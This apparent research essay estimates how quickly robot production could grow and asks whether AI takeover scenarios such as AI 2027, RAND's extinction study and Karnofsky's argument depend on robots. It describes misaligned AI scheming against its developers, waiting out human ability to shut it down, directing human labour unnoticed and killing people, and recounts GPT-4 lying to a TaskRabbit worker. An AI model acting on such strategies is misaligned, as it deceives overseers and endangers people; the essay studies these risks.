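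Forethought expects the industrial explosion to start later and go more slowly than the intelligence explosion. A company that has trained a new AI system can run millions of copies almost immediately, whereas a company with a perfect humanoid design would need years to produce millions of robots.

Growth would begin with human labour directed by AI systems, which would plan the work and advise each worker in real time. Fully autonomous robot factories would follow. Together, the machines would have to be able to make every part that any of them needs, but no single robot would have to copy itself. The last stage would be nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger structures.

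Small things tend to multiply faster than large ones. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought thinks robot numbers could eventually double in days or weeks. The comparison is evidence that complex things can multiply quickly, but fruit flies don't do industrial work, so it does not show whether machines that small could rebuild an industry.

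### A tenfold gain without better robots

Forethought estimates that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold by combining three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2× | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3× | The top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm |
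| More manual workers | 2× | People whose office jobs AI has taken over move to physical work |

Multiplying these gives 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. The result is probably too high. Top firms may do well partly because they employ the best workers, in which case the calculation counts some of the gain twice. They may also own better machines, which advice from an AI system cannot supply. Manual workers also far outnumber office workers worldwide, so moving every office worker into manual work would not double the manual workforce. If the gains were 1.5, 2 and 1.3 instead, output would rise about fourfold, but only if supplies of energy and materials kept up.

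Even a fourfold gain would be enormous, and poor robot manipulation would not delay it. People following AI instructions could also build the first robot factories.

### Two estimates of the first doubling

Forethought estimates the initial robot doubling time in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control it. One starts from how quickly factories produce enough to pay for more factories:

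doubling time ≈ value of physical capital ÷ value it adds each year

A $1 billion factory that adds $1 billion of value a year could pay for a copy of itself in one year. Forethought applies this to all of US manufacturing, which it says produced $2.6 billion of value in 2022 using $5.4 billion of capital. Both figures should be in trillions, but the error cancels out when one is divided by the other. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) gives value added of $2,684.5 billion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces data from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, gives fixed assets of $5,464 billion. With these figures, US manufacturing would take 2.04 years to pay for a copy of itself. Forethought also prints the formula upside down, which would give about six months, but it does the calculation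 correctly.

The official capital figure, from the Bureau's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Private Fixed Assets*, includes intellectual property as well as equipment and structures. Leaving out intellectual property would shorten the estimate, and so would allowing for compounding. If every new machine immediately helped to make more machines, the doubling time would be 0.69 × 2.04 years, or about 17 months. Other factors would lengthen it. Some output has to replace worn-out machines, and many factories make food or medicines and could not easily switch to making robots.

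Forethought adjusts the two-year figure to reach a doubling time of a year or less. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which would lengthen the doubling time. Wages make up roughly half the cost of producing capital, but Forethought expects the gains from running factories day and night to outweigh the cost of replacing those workers. It then assumes AI control would make everything two to four times faster.

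Forethought's other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought assumes a robot could do six times as much work, because it would work day and night (a factor of three) and be more productive than average (a factor of two). That work would be worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in 0.42 years, or about five months.

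But the $100,000 price is based on using existing factory space. To keep doubling the number of robots, companies would have to build new factories. They might normally spread a factory's cost over ten years of production. If the number of robots had to double in one year, that year's robots would have to cover the whole cost, so the factory cost per robot would be ten times as high. Companies would also have to build the factories far faster than usual, which is expensive. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to one to two years. It then halves this estimate to about a year or less, assuming that human desk work accounts for half the cost of a robot and that AI could do this work almost for free.

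The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both reach one year only after Forethought assumes a large saving from AI. Forethought also writes in its main text that the first doubling might take on the order of a year, but gives a few years in its appendix. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars all doubled in number about every two years when demand was high, so one to three years seems a reasonable estimate.

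The payback estimate also values a robot's work at today's wages, which would fall if millions of robots competed for the same jobs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a similar payback argument but points out that outside investors would fund expansion in addition to the robots' earnings, so growth would at first depend only on how quickly companies could build robots.

### An economy that builds its own workers

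The manufacturing figures leave out the mines, power stations and construction firms that factories depend on. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) includes them. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, used US government tables that record what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. One entry might be the electricity bought by aluminium smelters. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

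From such tables, economists can calculate the fastest rate at which all industries could grow together. In a simple version, *x* is a list of every industry's output, *Ax* is what the industries use up to produce it, and *Bx* is the capital they need. The economy can grow at a rate *g* if

*x* ≥ *Ax* + *gBx*

so that output covers both current needs and the new capital. Binder treats robots and computer chips as capital that the economy can produce like any other. He finds that a fully automated economy using 2017 production methods could double its output roughly every year, which corresponds to *g* of about 0.69. With construction delays, it would still double in well under two years. If half of its output went to people instead of growth, doubling would take 20 months.

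Today's economy grows far more slowly because it consumes about four-fifths of what it makes. Building many more factories would achieve little because workers can't be manufactured to staff them.

Binder's yearly doubling applies to an economy that is already automated. Reaching that point would take longer, because the machine tools for making robots are scarce. In his model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. Robot production goes from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years.

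Binder also calculates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks, compared with Forethought's initial estimate of five months. They value a robot's yearly work almost equally, Binder at about $263,000 and Forethought at about $240,000. The payback times differ mainly because Binder's robot is cheaper, at $30,000. He assumes that it does as much work per hour as a person who costs $30 an hour. If it took four times as long to do the same work, it would need 24 weeks to pay for itself.

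Binder's model is detailed for an economic model, but it can miss shortages of individual robot parts. An industry can have plenty of capacity overall and still make too little of one small part.

### Factories and gears

Denain and Rivière looked for such parts in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an April 2026 study for Epoch AI. In their scenario, robots suddenly become useful for most manual work at the end of 2027, money is no constraint, and human engineers and workers still run the expansion. The last column below gives their estimate of the yearly production rate the world could reach by the end of 2030.

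| Type of robot | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time of yearly output | Possible yearly rate by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million clearly achievable, 5–10 million plausible |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million clearly achievable, 8–15 million likely |
| Robot arms | 570,000 | 8 years | No estimate |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years | No detailed estimate |
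| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years | 100–200 million achievable, 300–500 million ambitious |

One forecast of robot production starts from past surges in demand. US production of fighter planes was growing 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War mobilisation and 2.8-fold a year afterwards, an acceleration of 2.2 times. In the cases the forecasters consider most comparable to robots, growth accelerated by 1.4 to 2.2 times. Applying this range to robots gave 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The war in Ukraine had a weaker effect, accelerating growth in world drone production by only about 1.2 times.

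Denain and Rivière then lowered the humanoid estimate to account for limits on factories and parts. A new robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if spending is unlimited, and two years or more in most Western countries. Refitting an American car plant can take six to ten months. Producing 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory space, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000–120,000.

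The floor-space figure assumes that one of the robot maker Agility's factories comes close to its target output. Denain and Rivière assume the factory makes about 6,000 robots a year, but it actually makes between 150 and 500. The assumption is more believable because car plants produce a similar number of vehicles per square foot.

The scarcest part is the high-precision reducer, a set of gears that lets a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a basic humanoid needs six, so current supply would allow at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Manufacturers could expand supply 10 to 30 times under strong demand, because making reducers doesn't take the cleanrooms or extreme precision that computer chips require.

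Better hands would make this shortage worse. Each hand of Tesla's current Optimus has about 50 actuators, the units that move its joints. If most makers copied that design, each robot could need three or more times as many reducers. Robots with simple grippers and very good software would therefore be quicker to mass-produce than robots with human-like hands.

Growth from 16,000 humanoids a year in 2025 to 10 million in 2030 would mean doubling production every six or seven months. That is faster than the one-year doubling time from Forethought, even though Denain and Rivière leave out robots building robots. A small robot industry could grow this fast because it can draw on the car plants, parts suppliers and workers of a much larger human industry. The slower pace of machines copying themselves starts to matter only once robots make up a large share of industry. An AI system that wanted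 rapid early growth would therefore need people to cooperate, or at least not to notice what they were helping to build.

### Minerals, repairs, permits and customers

Binder thinks there are enough minerals for economies far larger than today's. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would barely slow growth. Oil would run short after the economy had grown severalfold, and replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power would push the doubling time closer to two years. However, an input that makes up a small share of total cost can still cause a long delay. A shortage of reducers, the gearboxes used in robot joints, could stop a robot factory even though they are a tiny part of the world economy.

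Repairs could matter more, since robots that break quickly have to be replaced before their numbers can grow. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, express this as a ratio:

*P* = (*r* ÷ *δ*) × e^(*Ka*)

Here *r* is the number of new robots that each robot helps to build per year, and *δ* is the share of robots that retire each year. The last factor allows productivity to change as the number of robots, *a*, grows. Robots can increase their numbers through their own work only if *P* is greater than 1.

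For example, suppose that each robot adds 0.9 robots a year and that productivity stays constant. The number of robots doubles in about 10 months if they last ten years on average, and in about 21 months if they last two. If they last only one year, their number shrinks. Lee's worry about worn-out elbows therefore applies even to robots with perfect software. Chinese robot maker AgiBot told the Global Times that supply chains, quality control and long-term maintenance are "entirely separate challenges" from building a prototype (*Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth*, 2026).

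Permits and regulation would slow construction in some places, but Binder expects robot makers to move to wherever governments allow them. Most of the humanoid industry is already in China, as TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports for the first half of 2026. China could also support a much larger expansion than the American figures suggest. Its manufacturers added $4.7 trillion of value in 2024, compared with $2.9 trillion in the US, according to the American standards agency NIST.

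Robots may also be unable to do some jobs. If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. If production doubled every year, that would take a little over four years. However, Lee points out that workers have to be where the work is.

The shortage of customers is the clearest obstacle today. Denain and Rivière say most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Manufacturing accounted for 13% of shipments in the first half of 2026, and warehousing and logistics for 5%, according to Counterpoint Research (2026). Robots that could do most manual work would presumably find plenty of buyers. Poor manipulation therefore also delays mass production, because few companies will build factories for millions of robots that cannot yet do the work.

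### From 54,000 robots to ten million

Cotra guesses that today's AI systems depend on tens of millions of people, so a useful target is ten million humanoids, which is near the low end of that range. Reaching it from 20,000 takes a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings.

A starting figure of 20,000 is already too low, because AgiBot alone had built that many by September 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), a Russian report on Counterpoint's data, adds more than 16,000 in the third quarter, for a total above 38,000. Counterpoint's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* brings the total for the two years to about 54,000.

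| Start | Target | Doublings | Doubling every 6 months | Every 12 months | Every 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10 million | 9.0 | 4.5 years | 9 years | 18 years |
| 54,000 | 10 million | 7.5 | 3.8 years | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 54,000 | 100 million | 10.9 | 5.4 years | 10.9 years | 21.7 years |

Nobody knows the starting number exactly. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists estimates ranging from 19,100 worldwide to more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. For 2025, Fortune (2026) cites a count of just over 13,000. The total of 54,000 leaves out older robots and includes some that no longer work. But an error of a factor of two would change the answer by only one doubling.

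The doubling time matters much more. Shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier, so they doubled about every six months. Such rates are easier to sustain when the numbers are small. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000 shipments in 2030, with growth of nearly 95% a year, or a doubling roughly every 12 months.

The number of robots could also double faster as manufacturers gain experience. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If the growth rate doubled after every three, starting from a 12-month doubling time, growth from 54,000 to 10 million robots would take about 4.9 years instead of 7.5.

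Companies would keep building robots while manipulation was still being solved, so the delays from manipulation and manufacturing would partly overlap. On IDC's path, companies would have made about a million humanoids by the end of 2030. If the software arrived then and worked on those robots, reaching ten million would take a little over three more doublings. If the software needed new hands or stronger motors, most of the existing robots would be of little use. An AI system that needed ten million robots would therefore probably have to wait several years for manufacturing even after manipulation was solved, but the wait would be shorter if people had already built more usable robots.

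### Drones are already past this point

Factories built about 16 million drones in 2025, or ten million in roughly seven and a half months. At one doubling a year, humanoids would take seven and a half years to reach ten million. The drone total includes many that would make poor weapons, but production of small attack drones alone grew from workshops, with no traditional factories, to more than 2 million a year.

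Drone production can expand this quickly because drones do not need large numbers of precision reducers. Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to become the main constraint, and propellers are much easier to make than reducers.

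## Takeover scenarios with and without robots

Published accounts of AI takeover differ on when robots become necessary. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes AI systems that capture governments through software but kill almost everyone only after robots can run the economy. A 2025 report from the think tank RAND lists the ability to operate without human maintainers among four things an AI would need to cause extinction. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat humanity without bodies. All three involve a great deal of physical work, and people do most of it until near the end.

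### A takeover that waits for robots

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and has two endings. AI takes over in the ending where OpenBrain keeps racing a Chinese rival.

In the scenario AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs in the autumn of 2027 that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. The evidence is inconclusive and a rival is only two months behind, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using it. Agent-4 runs as 300,000 copies, each thinking at 60 times human speed. They design a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. Up to this point, the only physical work the AI systems need is done by people who already work in data centres and power stations.

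By December, senior officials are consulting Agent-5 for hours a day. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that their scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. In their view, December is probably the last month in which humans have any plausible chance of controlling their own future. Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but it keeps giving advice instead because people could probably still switch it off.

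In 2028 Agent-5 begins to need many more workers. The American and Chinese systems each warn their own government about the other side's weapons, and both countries set up special economic zones with hardly any regulation. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high wages and build factories, while Agent-5 gives them detailed instructions through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses. The factories make robots, which help build better factories. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month. That is a higher rate than Denain and Rivière thought plausible for humanoids after three years of all-out expansion. The story reaches it in about one year because superintelligent systems are managing everything.

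In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their AI systems with a joint one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the goals of both predecessors. Robots now do nearly all the useful work. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that the remaining people are in the way of its expansion. It kills most of them with biological weapons, and drones kill the survivors, while the robots keep working.

In the AI 2027 scenario, two and a half years pass between the loss of control and the killing. Co-author Eli Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the AI waits to make "really, really sure" that it has a self-sufficient base, although he added that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the same reason for the year 2030. Robots therefore determine when people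 die in this scenario but have almost no effect on when people lose control.

### RAND's four requirements

RAND set a much higher bar, the death of every human. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in his Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by examining three kinds of catastrophe. The conclusions below come from Vermeer's article and The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length.

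| Route | RAND's conclusion | Whose hands |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction, even with all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads | People have already built the weapons, and an AI would most likely reach them through computer networks |
| Engineered disease | The team could not rule out extinction | Human helpers or generally capable robots |
| Deliberate global warming with very powerful greenhouse gases | A true extinction threat, though it is unclear how AI would help to cause it | Presumably the workers at chemical plants |

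Killing everyone would be difficult because there are so many people in so many places. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI system would have to find and kill the survivors while the society that supplied its electricity was collapsing. According to the report, the infrastructure that AI currently relies on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died.

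The RAND team concluded that to cause human extinction, an AI would need to have that objective, control the relevant physical systems, be able to persuade people and avoid detection, and be able to keep going without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing. Weak robot hands would then be a real obstacle, because they would make it harder for an AI to control physical systems and to keep going without human maintainers.

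Vermeer's later work at RAND deals with robots directly. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), which he wrote with three others, reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants acted as the US president's top security advisers. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots might one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In that scenario, ordinary customers would have bought the robots and put them where an AI could use them. The paper's main concern is robots that are mobile, dexterous and able to run advanced AI onboard. It predicts that existing safeguards for computer-controlled machinery will reduce the danger if people apply them properly.

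### Hundreds of millions of minds without bodies

Karnofsky wrote *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* in Cold Takes for readers who found the idea of AI fighting humanity absurd. By "defeat" he means that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers had mostly assumed superintelligent AI, but Karnofsky thinks AI systems about as capable as people would be dangerous enough, because there could be so many of them.

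He estimates their number from the computing power needed to train such a system, which is far greater than the power needed to run it. He assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that one copy then uses 10¹⁴ a second:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

The computers used to train the system could run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces and around 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers. Karnofsky compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

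But all of these copies would be remote workers. They could trade shares, design weapons and write software without hands. For nearly everything else, in Karnofsky's scenario they would rely on people or on machines that people have built. The AI systems would need somewhere to keep their servers safe from shutdown, and human allies would rent or buy the property. The allies might do it for money, out of fear, or because the systems had promised to treat them better after the takeover. Workers or manufacturing robots would build the military equipment. Drones that armies had already placed under AI control, or robots that the systems operated remotely, could do the fighting.

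Karnofsky makes a good case that AI systems could begin a takeover without bodies of their own, but it is much less clear whether they could finish one without human labour. He suggests that a well-armed AI headquarters might be safe from attack, as many small countries are today. But small countries import most of what they use. A headquarters full of servers would need replacement chips from an industry with thousands of suppliers, so it could hold its territory for as long as people kept trading with it.

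Karnofsky restated his argument in an interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), which also covers the possibility that misaligned AI would not kill everyone.

### Gaining power, keeping it and surviving alone

AI systems need enough people or weapons to obey them at the decisive moment to gain power. Agent-5 gets people to obey it through advice alone. Lifland thinks a misaligned system would usually be better off staying with its company than leaving, partly because the leading companies control most of the world's AI chips. Officials would also come to rely on it, and it could then direct "the most powerful people in the world".

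An AI system could take over by force without killing many people. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) criticises RAND for treating mass killing as the way to take over. It points out that the Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or 0.01% of the Dutch population. This is a good objection to using extinction as the test for takeover. But German troops had already invaded the Netherlands, and they stayed for five years to enforce the surrender. An AI system that threatened a country would also need somebody or something to occupy it, or local officials willing to carry out its orders.

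Without capable robots, AI systems that ruled a country would need people to keep running the power stations and replacing broken servers. Dictators also depend on other people's work, and some have ruled for decades because people kept working for pay or out of fear. Workers could cut off an AI ruler's electricity, but dictators face a similar risk because their bodyguards can kill them. AI systems that ruled through human workers would have taken over even if nobody had died.

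Killing everyone and continuing to exist is the only one of the three outcomes that, by definition, requires self-sufficiency. An AI system that was indifferent to its own survival could kill everyone without being self-sufficient, as long as it lasted until the damage could continue without it. With a disease, it might have to keep operating through the collapse of society to reach isolated survivors. With greenhouse gases, it might not have to last nearly that long, because the gases stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years and would keep warming the planet after the last server failed. The Sociable's summary of the RAND report lists three minimum capabilities for this route, and surviving without maintainers is not among them. Vermeer's claim that an AI would fail without all four capabilities therefore looks too strong.

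Indifference to their own survival is probably uncommon in systems that make long-term plans, since a system that no longer exists can't pursue its goals. In *AI 2027*, individual copies of Agent-4 are indifferent to being shut down, but the collective tries to preserve itself because surviving helps it achieve its other goals. The more likely exceptions are a system with a short-term goal and a system following the orders of a person who wants everyone dead. The second case would be misuse, and giving the AI better goals of its own would not protect against it.

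Even a self-sufficient AI might leave people alive. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, although many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story. He thinks keeping people alive would set the AI back very little, perhaps by slightly slowing its industrial build-up, so even a faint concern for them might be enough. He therefore considers the story's ending less likely than the loss of control that comes before it.

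### The timeline with late robots

The dates below assume that robots good enough to replace human workers arrive five or ten years later than in *AI 2027*, and that this delays only the events that depend on them.

| Event | Who does the physical work | Original date | Robots 5 years late | Robots 10 years late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 designs a successor that serves it | Existing data-centre and power-station staff | November 2027 | Same | Same |
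| Officials come to rely on Agent-5, and people effectively lose control | The same staff | December 2027 | Same | Same |
| AI systems direct the building of factories and weapons | Human workers | 2028 | Same | Same |
| The US and China switch to a joint AI system | People replacing the chips | 2029 | Same | Same |
| Factories make a million capable robots a month | Human workers, then robots | End of 2028 | End of 2033 | End of 2038 |
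| AI kills almost everyone and continues alone | Robots and drones | Mid-2030 | Mid-2035 | Mid-2040 |

Only the last two rows change. The AI systems would also have less reason to kill people in 2030. In the story, they do it because the robot economy has filled its zones and large parts of the ocean and needs the land where people live. An economy that still ran on human labour would expand more slowly and would need its workers. The weapons of 2028 and 2029 would mostly stay on schedule, because people could assemble them and attack drones don't need to manipulate objects.

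A ten-year delay is hard to reconcile with the rest of the story, though. Agent-5 does the equivalent of a century of work in the first half of 2028. It would presumably fix bad robot software within weeks, so the delay would have to come from hardware tests and factory building. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* similarly distinguishes bottlenecks to AI progress, such as computing power, from bottlenecks to automation, such as the time needed to build factories. Late robots are a bottleneck to automation, whereas *AI 2027* mainly disputes the bottlenecks to AI progress, on the grounds that smarter researchers can use the same computers more efficiently.

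Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also revised their dates for AI itself. In the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) from AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he directs, Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimated that AI progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. If progress had run at that rate since the scenario was published in April 2025 and continued to do so, the loss of control would move from December 2027 to between spring 2028 and early 2029. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

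Slower AI progress would not necessarily make people safer, because robots would have more time to improve before superintelligence arrives. Lifland's median estimate for the time from automated coding to superintelligence is two years, but he gives roughly a one-in-five chance that it takes more than ten. By then, millions of capable robots might already be in use, and a superintelligent system would never have to depend on people for physical work.

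The same applies to deliberate delay. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that calls for holding back superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, stress that it is a proposal rather than a prediction. The delay would give researchers time to make AI safe and governments time to spread power more widely, and those benefits could easily be worth more than a period in which AI depends on people for physical work. But the plan should not also count on robots still being clumsy in 2040.

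### Growing an industry instead of building one

Robots would matter much less if a superintelligent system could grow what it needed using nanotechnology, such as the tiny self-copying machines in Cotra's forecast. In its discussion of growth rates, *AI 2027* suggests an engineered alga that no existing organism could digest, which would double twice a day and cover the oceans within two months. Specially designed predators would then turn it into useful products for floating factories.

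The arithmetic is sound, since a single cell covering 10 square micrometres would need about 85 doublings to cover the world's oceans, which takes about six weeks at two doublings a day. Real algae also multiply quickly, but they soon run short of nutrients such as iron and nitrogen. An engineered alga would need the same elements or a way to do without them. It would also have to keep doing what its designers wanted over all those generations, but mutants that put that energy into growth would tend to spread faster.

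Commenters on Astral Codex Ten have raised a more general objection from biology. One wrote that the "gray goo" hypothesis, in which self-copying machines consume everything, has no grounding in biology or biochemistry. Commenters also argued that a designer would struggle to find a strategy that life has not already tried. The reply was that large animals would have benefited from machine guns for just as long, and evolution never produced any. This answers the argument from evolution, but it doesn't show that self-copying machines would work, and people needed their hands to make machine guns.

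Living cells prove that physics allows molecular machines to copy themselves, but cells have never made a computer chip. To outlive humanity, AI systems would need electricity and chips, or something that could replace the chips. A biological weapon, however deadly, would not provide these, because it could not do the jobs of the people it killed.

RAND left nanotechnology out of its analysis, and Vermeer mentions it only as something that people with extreme views expect. The Existential Risk Observatory objects that the report gives no reason why a future AI should limit itself to nuclear weapons, disease and the climate. The objection is fair, since a superintelligent system might well find something the RAND team did not think of. However, nobody can predict when an unspecified invention will arrive, and even this one would start in a laboratory, where people or machines would have to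 make the first samples and find out why they failed. Because such an invention is possible, clumsy robots are not a guarantee against takeover, but the possibility is a poor basis for predicting that they will make no difference.

### Does needing people make AI systems safer?

If AI systems need human workers, they have a reason to keep those workers alive, and people have longer to notice that something is wrong. AI 2027 gives some support to this. In its scenario, Agent-5 never attempts an open coup in 2027 because people could still shut it down. If robots arrived ten years later than in the scenario, people would keep that ability until about 2040. But AI 2027 predicts that people won't use it, and so will lose control in December 2027.

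That prediction becomes harder to believe as the wait gets longer. In the original story, Consensus-1 and its predecessors have to keep everyone's trust for two and a half years, through one American presidential election. If robots came five years late, the AIs would have to keep it for seven and a half years, through two elections. If robots came ten years late, they would have to keep it for twelve and a half years, through three elections. How much the delay helps depends on how likely people are to find out and act in any given year. The chances below are invented for illustration.

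| Yearly chance that people stop the AI | AI still in control after 2.5 years | After 7.5 years | After 12.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 93% | 88% |
| 10% | 77% | 45% | 27% |

If people are still watching for signs of trouble and can act on what they find, a delay in capable robots makes a takeover much less likely to last. If they have stopped watching, ten more years of delay make little difference. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect something closer to the second case. In their scenario, researchers who warned about AI are mocked because the disasters they predicted have not happened, and everyone else becomes more trusting with each week that passes without one.

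Economic dependence would also make the AI systems harder to shut down. By 2028 the fictional officials feel that losing Agent-5 would be like losing their laptop and their best friend at once. Investors have put trillions of dollars into the zones, and many households live on money from the AI economy. Although the AI systems still need people at this stage, the dependence is now mutual. A government that shut them down would cause an immediate crisis, and most voters do not believe in the crisis it would be trying to prevent.

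Such a system loses little by waiting. Lifland told AXRP that the few galaxies that drift out of reach every year are too small a share of the total to matter, though some people argue that this loss would make an AI with cosmic ambitions hurry. He thinks the larger risk of waiting is that people might take back control, but the AI systems in his story are confident that this won't happen.

They can be confident partly because they have no serious rivals. OpenBrain is far ahead of other American companies, and the Chinese system is willing to make a deal. Lifland now expects a closer race between companies, with more centres of power to check one another. Waiting would then be riskier for any one system. Companies replace their models frequently, so a system that waited ten years for robots would have to pass its goals on to many successors or lose its influence to a competitor's model. Lifland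 thinks AI systems might be better than people at giving a successor the goals they intend, mainly because they could put far more work into it, but he is unsure. Competition among companies may therefore discourage waiting more than clumsy robots do.

Another weakness of mutual need is that it protects only the people who are needed. If AI systems relied on 30 million people, in line with Cotra's guess, that would be less than 0.4% of the world's population. The number needed would really be higher, because those workers need food, medicine and families, but it could still leave out most of humanity. Lifland described a scenario by another writer in which an AI that still depends on people releases a disease for which it already has vaccines, then gives them only to countries that agree to help it.

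Once robots are good enough to replace human workers, people lose any protection that comes from being needed. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, asked Lifland about an earlier guest's argument that people might keep their property even then. The guest, Guive Assadi, had argued that if many AI systems with different goals traded under human property law, each might respect the property of humans who were no longer needed, for fear that more capable systems would otherwise take its own property later. Lifland replied that intelligence has limits, so at some point no more capable system would be coming. Filan thought that point might be very far off.

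## AI systems that use people as their hands

In most takeover scenarios, people do physical work on an AI system's instructions, at least at first. Since 2023, researchers and companies have tried small versions of this, including shops with AI managers and a test in which a language model hired an odd-job worker. Finding willing people has been much easier than managing them well.

### The TaskRabbit worker

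The best-known case is from 2023, when OpenAI's model GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, and denied being a robot. The evaluation group ARC Evals, which later became METR, ran the test. Its account, *The TaskRabbit example*, is less dramatic than the story that spread.

The evaluators gave GPT-4 a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. They told it to hire someone to open an account with a service that solves CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles websites use to keep out bots. GPT-4 could not operate a browser, so a researcher typed and clicked for it and described the results in text.

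GPT-4 wrote the advert, offered $20 and picked a worker, who opened the account within about 15 minutes of saying hello. But logging in required solving another CAPTCHA. GPT-4 planned to delegate this to a second copy of itself, so the researcher replaced that plan with a hint that the worker could solve CAPTCHAs. The worker solved one, but the site then required another, and the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether the client was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, and claimed to have a vision impairment. The worker then sent the second answer, but GPT-4 left a five-star review and a 10% tip before entering it, and the CAPTCHA had expired by then. The researcher ended the test there.

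GPT-4 could therefore describe a job, hold a conversation and invent an excuse, but it never gained access to the account. The evaluators told it to hire someone, so the test isn't evidence that it would have thought of doing so itself. The practical obstacles have shrunk since then. Consumer AI agents launched in 2026 can send email and make purchases, and hiring someone for a small job usually takes little more than that.

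### A marketplace with few completed jobs

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs through a direct software connection. In December its home page, *Hire humans for any task*, advertised more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile only means that somebody signed up, and the page didn't give the number of completed jobs.

The only detailed count of completed jobs is very low. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 adverts that were public on 20 February. Posters had marked 37 as completed, but only two of those had a record of a hired worker. Some adverts sought hundreds of people for the same task, such as following a social-media account, so the 303 adverts offered 12,049 places. Workers had filled under 3% of them. The paper's claim that 97.4% of the adverts were at least partly filled must be a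 mistake, since its own table lists more than half as still open.

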